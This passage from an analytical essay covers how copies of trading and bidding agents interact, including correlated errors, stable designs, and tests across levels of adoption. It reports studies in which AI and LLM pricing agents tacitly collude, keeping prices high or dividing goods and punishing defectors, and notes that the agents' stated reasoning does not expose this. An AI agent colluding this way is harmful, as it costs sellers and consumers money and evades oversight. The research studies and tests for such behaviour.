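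Few firms yet give agents that much freedom. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the results of an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

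Rules that apply to one firm at a time may also miss the problem. Lincoln Booth, a law student at Oxford, argues that UK and EU law covers much of what individual trading systems do, but doesn't clearly apply to a crowd that emerges from systems that each behave lawfully. A summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026).

### When agreement corrects a price

More accurate traders can produce a less accurate price if their errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a share is worth $100 and its price settles at the average of all the traders' estimates. If a hundred people each miss by about $20, independently of one another, most of their errors cancel and the price is off by about $20/√100 = $2. If a hundred copies of a model replace them, and each misses by $5 in the same direction, the price is off by $5, more than twice as much as before, even though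 each trader's error is only a quarter as large.

The copies would still improve a market with fewer than 16 independent traders, since 20/√16 = 5. A large mixture of different models, each as accurate as the copies but with errors correlated at 0.48, would be off by about $3.50, which is better than copies of one model but worse than the crowd of less accurate people.

Shared errors are less dangerous when the agents estimate value from something other than the price, such as a company's earnings. Copies that think a share is worth $105 will stop buying at $105. But if they buy because the price is rising, or sell because it has become volatile, their own trades give them more reason to continue. This is why the forecasts in Saxena and colleagues' market could drift so far from 60, and why Kohli's advisers all sold in the same few days.

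Traders with better information could limit the damage by betting against the copies, since they can profit by selling when the price is too high and waiting for it to fall. They would need enough money to hold out until then, and a reason not to trade the same way as the copies. The advanced models in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets had shown that they could find the fundamental price, but following the trend was often more profitable when they traded among trend-followers.

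## Designing and testing a bidder that will meet its own copies

Someone who releases a bidding or trading agent seldom knows how many other people will run it. Testing it against other people's programs or against its own copies covers only the extremes, where none or all of the other bidders are copies. An agent can pass either test and still lose money in a market where half the bidders use it.

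### Three separate demands

A bidder that may meet its copies should score well against varied rivals, score well among copies, and resist invasion by a lone agent of another design. A design can do any one of these and fail at the other two, as in this invented market where bidders meet two at a time. Grabber bids high for the best goods, Sharer spreads its bids, and Spoiler bids up whatever its rival wants. Each number is the row design's score against the column design.

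| | Against Grabber | Against Sharer | Against Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabber | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Sharer | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Spoiler | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Grabber averages 5 against the other two designs, while Sharer and Spoiler each average only 1 against their rivals, so Grabber would win a tournament in which no design played its own copies. But two Grabbers lose 4 each when they meet, and both other designs do better than that against a Grabber. Sharers do best among copies, making 6 each, but a lone Grabber among them makes 10 against each Sharer it meets. Spoilers do badly against every design, including their own, but a group of them resists invasion because a Spoiler makes 1 against another Spoiler, while the other designs make nothing against one.

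Biologists have a precise version of this third demand. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973 to explain why fights between animals of one species are usually limited. Let *u*(*S*, *T*) be the score of design *S* against design *T*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other design *T*, either

*u*(*S*, *S*) > *u*(*T*, *S*)

or

*u*(*S*, *S*) = *u*(*T*, *S*) and *u*(*S*, *T*) > *u*(*T*, *T*)

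Under the first condition, a newcomer scores less against the copies than they score against one another. Under the second, a newcomer does equally well against the copies but scores less against its own kind than the copies do.

Spoiler is the only evolutionarily stable design in the table, although bidders in a market full of Spoilers earn a sixth of what they would in a market full of Sharers. Without Spoilers, neither Grabbers nor Sharers can take over. If a share *f* of the bidders are Grabbers, a Grabber averages 10 − 14*f* and a Sharer averages 6 − 4*f*. Both average 4.4 when *f* is 0.4. ATTac-2001 and EarlyBidder were similar in that each did better when it was rare.

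### What a learning agent can guarantee

Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes three criteria for agents that play the same two-player game many times. Against a chosen class of opponents, the agent's average score should come close to what the best possible response would earn. Against any opponent, it should come close to the security value, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In self-play, where the opponent is a copy, the agent should do about as well as in the worst equilibrium, leaving out any that another equilibrium improves on for at least one player without making the other worse off.

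In the game of Chicken, each player dares or yields. If only one dares, that player scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both yield, each scores 2, and if both dare, each scores 0. The self-play criterion requires a score of only 1 here, because one player daring while the other yields is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for both players. Copies that took turns daring would average 2.5 each.

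Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, therefore set a stricter requirement that copies reach a result that nobody could improve for one of them without making the other worse off. They also extended the criteria to games with any number of players, where some are copies, some belong to the expected class of opponents and the rest may do anything. In one of their algorithms, copies recognise each other by a signal. Each plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then a different one, a pattern that an opponent choosing its actions with fixed probabilities is very unlikely to produce. The copies then try out joint plans, and each switches with some probability to a plan that more of them are using.

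Tests also showed the need for a separate self-play criterion. Powers and Shoham ran a tournament over a wide range of games. Two of the entrants were "bully" strategies, which choose the action that gives them the highest payoff if the opponent plays its best response. The stronger of the two did well against opponents that learn, but both ranked near the bottom when playing their own copies.

In some games, no design can meet every demand. If copies in Chicken guarantee themselves the security value of 1 against any opponent, an outsider that dares in every round can force them to yield. The outsider then scores 4, while the copies average 2.5 among themselves. The copies could deter the outsider only by daring back and accepting zero, which would break their guarantee. Powers and colleagues use this example to show that guaranteeing safety can rule out resisting invasion, since resistance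 may require accepting losses to punish an outsider.

### Testing from one copy to a full set

A designer can use the toy hotel market to test a program at every level of adoption. Suppose the program always picks the Grand and bids full value, while its rivals choose a hotel by tossing a coin. The designer starts with one copy and adds more until all eight agents are copies. At each stage, the designer also replaces one copy with a coin-flipper to see what that copy's owner would have earned with the other program.

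| Copies among eight agents | Average profit of a copy | Average profit of the coin-flippers beside them | Average profit of a coin-flipper in one copy's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | 406 | 412 |
| 2 | 322 | 359 | 406 |
| 3 | 150 | 272 | 359 |
| 4 | −56 | 169 | 272 |
| 5 | −263 | 100 | 169 |
| 6 | −400 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | −400 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | −400 | – | 100 |

An ordinary tournament would show only the first row, where the program beats its rivals by 451 to 406. With two copies, each owner would already gain 406 − 322 = 84 points by switching to the other program. That is more than double the 37 points by which the copies trail their neighbours, because switching also reduces the crowding. An owner should therefore look at the gain from switching if the aim is to make money, and at the lead only if it is to win a tournament.

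Plotting a copy's profit against the number of copies helps to show how they affect one another. A steady fall, as here, means that each new copy adds to the competition. A sudden drop suggests a threshold in the auction's rules, such as the one that a third high bidder crossed in the 2000 travel game. A flat curve means that the copies don't reduce one another's profit. A rising curve could mean that they coordinate well or that they hold prices down together. Recording the seller's revenue and the total value of the goods to their buyers helps to distinguish these two explanations.

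The test has to include the full set, which the experiments with ATTac-2001 lacked. The outsiders should also be harder to beat than an agent that chooses at random, and ideally at least one should be trained to exploit the copies.

The designer should then repeat the test with retraining, so that the copies learn from the games they are playing. If their losses disappear, the old forecasts caused them, and the designer can train the program among copies from the start, as the search for self-confirming forecasts does. If the copies swing between options, they may need to learn in smaller steps or make private random draws. If losses remain after these changes, they probably come from the market's rules.

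Another run of the test compares shared with private information. In the shared version, every copy gets the same client, the same price history and the same random numbers. For example, eight coin-flippers that start their random number generators from the same value pick the same hotel and lose 400 every time. A design that does well only with private information depends on differences between copies that its users may not provide.

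Copies with different histories also need testing, because a newly started copy may not behave like an experienced one. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents set prices for rival firms. In three of five markets, both agents came to charge well above the competitive price. Each of those three markets then ran for ten more periods. Both prices stayed in the same high range in all 30 periods when the original agents continued, but in only nine of 30 when a fresh copy replaced one of them. The fresh copies opened with even higher prices, so the replacement disrupted the pricing pattern but did not restore competition.

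### Bidders that share out the goods and punish defectors

Copies that do well together may do so at the seller's expense. In *Self-enforcing Strategic Demand Reduction* (2002), Reitsma, Peter Stone and colleagues built a bidder whose copies could do this in a simulated US spectrum auction. Stone and one of those colleagues, Michael Littman, had also worked on ATTac-2000.

The simulation had 163 licences, five large bidders that represented national phone companies, and five secondary bidders that represented about 75 regional ones. The secondary bidders would pay about 75% of what the large ones would, which put a floor under prices. In the basic program, called Knapsack, a large bidder bid each round for the most profitable set of licences it could afford, without considering its rivals.

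The bidders would make more through demand reduction, which means bidding for fewer items than they want. In Reitsma and colleagues' example, two bidders with $15 each compete for two items worth $10 each. When both bid for both items, they push the price to $8 and make $2 each. If each bids for only one item, both make $9.

The new program produced this division without any messages. The first large bidder to hold the highest bid on a licence "owned" it, and the other large bidders stayed away. An unlucky bidder could take licences from the others until it had at least 90% of the average share of what it wanted. Bidders could cheat by exploiting this rule, so the full version also checked for any bidder that had an unusually large share and still bid on licences belonging to two or more others. After five such rounds, the owners gave first priority to winning back the licences that bidder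 had taken.

The table gives average profits relative to a market where all five large bidders use Knapsack.

| Large bidders | Profit of a Knapsack bidder | Profit of a sharing bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Five Knapsack | 1.00 | – |
| Five sharing | – | 1.51 |
| One Knapsack, four sharing without punishment | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| One Knapsack, four sharing with punishment | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Two Knapsack, three sharing with punishment | 1.03 | 1.01 |

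Without punishment, a bidder that goes back to Knapsack raises its profit from 1.51 to 1.63. With punishment, its profit drops to 1.02. A second bidder's profit would also fall if it defected, from 1.17 to 1.03.

Punishment slightly reduces the other four bidders' profits, from 1.22 to 1.17, which points to a weakness in the strategy. In Reitsma and colleagues' simplified two-bidder table of their results, two sharing bidders score 3 each, whether or not they would punish. Knapsack scores 5 against a bidder that doesn't punish and 1 against one that does. Sharing with punishment is therefore an equilibrium, but it isn't evolutionarily stable, because a version that never punishes does just as well while nobody cheats and can spread unnoticed. If a share *r* of the sharing bidders no longer punish, a Knapsack bidder averages 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r*. Once *r* is above one half, this exceeds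 the 3 that bidders score by sharing.

Almost all of the bidders' extra profit came from paying the seller less. Under Knapsack, they paid about 84% of what their licences were worth to them and kept 16%. When all five shared, they paid 76% and kept 24%, a margin 50% larger. The auction's anti-collusion rules banned the bidders from exchanging information, but the program used only public bids. In *Making More from Less*, Weber (1997) had already drawn examples of how real bidders might do this from the first US auction of licences for broadband mobile services.

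### Low prices that nobody enforces

Learning agents can also reduce a seller's revenue without dividing up the goods or punishing anyone. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied two agents that repeatedly bid for the same kind of item, worth 1 to one of them and 0.5 to the other. Each shifted towards the bids that would have earned the most in past rounds. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the average price settled at about 0.27. Theory suggests that both agents should bid their true values, which would make the price 0.5.

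The agent with the lower value loses at every bid below 0.5, so all those bids earn it zero and it has no reason to prefer the highest. Its bids spread across the range from zero to 0.5, and they set the price the winner pays. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the winner has a reason to bid just enough to win, and the loser would profit by outbidding it if the price were low. In simulations of this auction, the price settled near 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan also proved that, for a large class of learning methods, this is the only price at which the bidding can settle.

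Agents that run on language models can also end up with low prices in first-price auctions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete in 300 auctions for an item worth the same amount, *v*, to both. If the agents compete fully, both bid about *v* and make almost nothing. This happened when the researchers told them in the prompt that higher bids win more often, and the average profit was 0.006*v*. When the researchers instead told them that lower bids mean lower payments, the average profit was 0.115*v*. Both statements are true, and the researchers didn't mention cooperation in either prompt.

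In most later experiments, the agents are sellers, who gain by keeping prices up. Fish and colleagues first ran their pricing experiment with GPT-4. When they repeated it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was still high, at 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

Differences between the agents sometimes weaken this effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran agents on DeepSeek-R1 and told some to care about long-term profit and others only about present profit.

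| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three identical patient agents | 36% |
| Four identical patient agents | 11% |
| Five identical patient agents | 3% |

Mixing models is a less reliable remedy. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers running inexpensive models from four companies. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Copies of GPT-5 nano earned none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, mixed markets were no more competitive than markets of copies, and those that included Gemini were more collusive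 than single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. The number of sellers is no safeguard either, since four copies kept prices high with some models but not with others.

### Where avoiding collisions ends and suppressing competition begins

The toy hotel market contains a little of both. When all eight agents pick the Grand, six of them travel, and their trips are worth 6,600 in total. When five pick the Grand and three pick the Inn, all eight travel, and their trips are worth 8,500. Spreading out therefore adds 1,900 of value. But one room at the Grand stays empty, although it would be worth 100 more to a guest than a room at the Inn. A sixth bid would set off a price spike, so the agents give up that 100 to keep the price at zero.

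Lower revenue for the seller doesn't prove that bidders are suppressing competition. The Grand collects 6,600 when all the agents crowd into it, but only because they have made a mistake. A fairer comparison is with the prices at which demand matches supply, which are 100 at the Grand and zero at the Inn. Six agents would then stay at the Grand and two at the Inn, and the hotels would collect 600. Copies that hold back to avoid paying more than these prices are preventing a needless collision, but copies that hold back to pay less are reducing demand.

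However, demand reduction isn't necessarily collusion, because a large bidder can gain by asking for less on its own, as Ausubel and colleagues showed. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion also requires enforcement, meaning that a group member that competes harder ends up worse off. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price or trade more aggressively for one period, and comparing its rival's reaction with what happens in the unaltered market.

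Profits alone are not enough to tell how copies will respond to a rival that deviates. In one trading market, copies of a small language model that had trained against one another earned about 15% more than under competition, roughly what a cartel would earn. But when one copy was forced to deviate, it earned more and its rival did not react. The copies had learned the same habit, which an outsider could exploit. In a pricing market, Tran and Yu trained some agents against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. Both kinds earned cartel profits among their own copies. Only the second kind matched a rival's price cuts, and this made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

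The test of any design whose profits rise with the number of copies should therefore include a forced deviation. Reading the agents' written reasoning is no substitute, because it cannot reveal collusion on its own, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). By the forced-deviation test, the spectrum bidders that punished defectors were colluding, and Reitsma and colleagues call the bidders' behaviour implicit collusion. The two learners in the second-price auction were not colluding, although the seller lost money there too.

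Competition law mostly targets agreements and may not reach agents that never communicate, but the people who choose the agents are at greater legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that calls it a red flag to adopt a pricing algorithm on the understanding that competitors will also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. A designer who advertises a bidder as more profitable when rivals also run it should be able to show that the extra profit comes from avoiding waste.

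### Telling agents how similar they are

Agents might coordinate better if they knew how alike they were. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six of the nine went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at most 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and never at higher scores.

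Many of the models reasoned that a similar agent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to mutual cooperation. This reasoning works in the prisoner's dilemma because both players should do the same thing. Copies that need different hotels can't use it to decide which of them goes where. In Chicken, the scores affected the models' choices mostly when similarity was low.

Knowing that they are similar can still help copies choose better odds. In the version of Chicken described above, each player dares two-thirds of the time in the equilibrium where both randomise, for an average payoff of 1.33. If each assumes that its copy will use the same odds it does, the best choice is to dare one time in six, which raises the average to 2.08, still less than the 2.5 from taking turns.

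The benefit is less certain in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues model similarity as the probability *b* that another agent would change its strategy in the same way. They show that an equilibrium based on this reasoning falls short of the best common strategy by at most

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

where *n* is the number of agents and *R* is the gap between an agent's best and worst possible scores. If *b* is 0.95, this is 5% of *R* for two agents but 30% for eight.

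Agents may also trust a worthless similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. A rival could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting. In an auction, cooperation between bidders often means both ask for less, so a similarity score may be better at helping copies hold prices down than at keeping them from competing for the same hotel. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties.

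### When the market's rules have to change

A designer can add private random draws and train the program among copies, but these measures help only partly in an anonymous sale with sealed bids. With coin tosses, the eight hotel agents still earn much less than they would from an even split, and they can base their odds on the number of copies present only if they know or learn that number. In the component market, only a change in the suppliers' rules removed the opportunity to profit by ordering first.

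Another remedy for the exposure problem is to accept bids on whole packages, such as all the nights of a client's stay, though only the market's organiser can do this. The agent then gets the whole package or pays nothing.

Package bids alone don't stop copies from bidding for the same thing. If the toy agents could bid on a flight and a room together, all eight might bid for a trip to the Grand, and competition would raise its price until the winners gained nothing. Nobody would lose the 400 for a wasted flight, but two clients would stay at home while the Inn stood empty. The organiser can prevent this by also accepting alternatives, so that each agent can bid up to 1,100 for a trip to the Grand and up to 1,000 for a trip to the Inn, but win only one of them. The identical agents can then all submit the same bids, because the auctioneer uses them to send six clients to the Grand and two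 to the Inn, breaking ties at random. With flights at 400, rooms at the Grand at 100 and rooms at the Inn at zero, every agent makes 600.

Finding the best combination of package bids is a hard computing problem when there are many goods. This was one reason the US government had not yet adopted package bidding in its spectrum auctions when Reitsma and colleagues wrote. For auctions without package bids, they suggest that sellers set higher minimum bids or hide who holds each licence. Hiding the holders would make their program impossible to run, but it would also deprive bidders of information that can help the licences go to the companies that value them most.

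Package bidding can make collusion easier. Kasberger and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction*, analysed a package format that several European countries have used to sell spectrum. They found that sufficiently similar bidders can collude in it without risk, and proposed a change to the rules on bidding activity to prevent this. Copies that serve similar clients are about as alike as bidders can be, so an organiser that adopts package bidding to protect them from exposure may also need to protect the seller from collusion.
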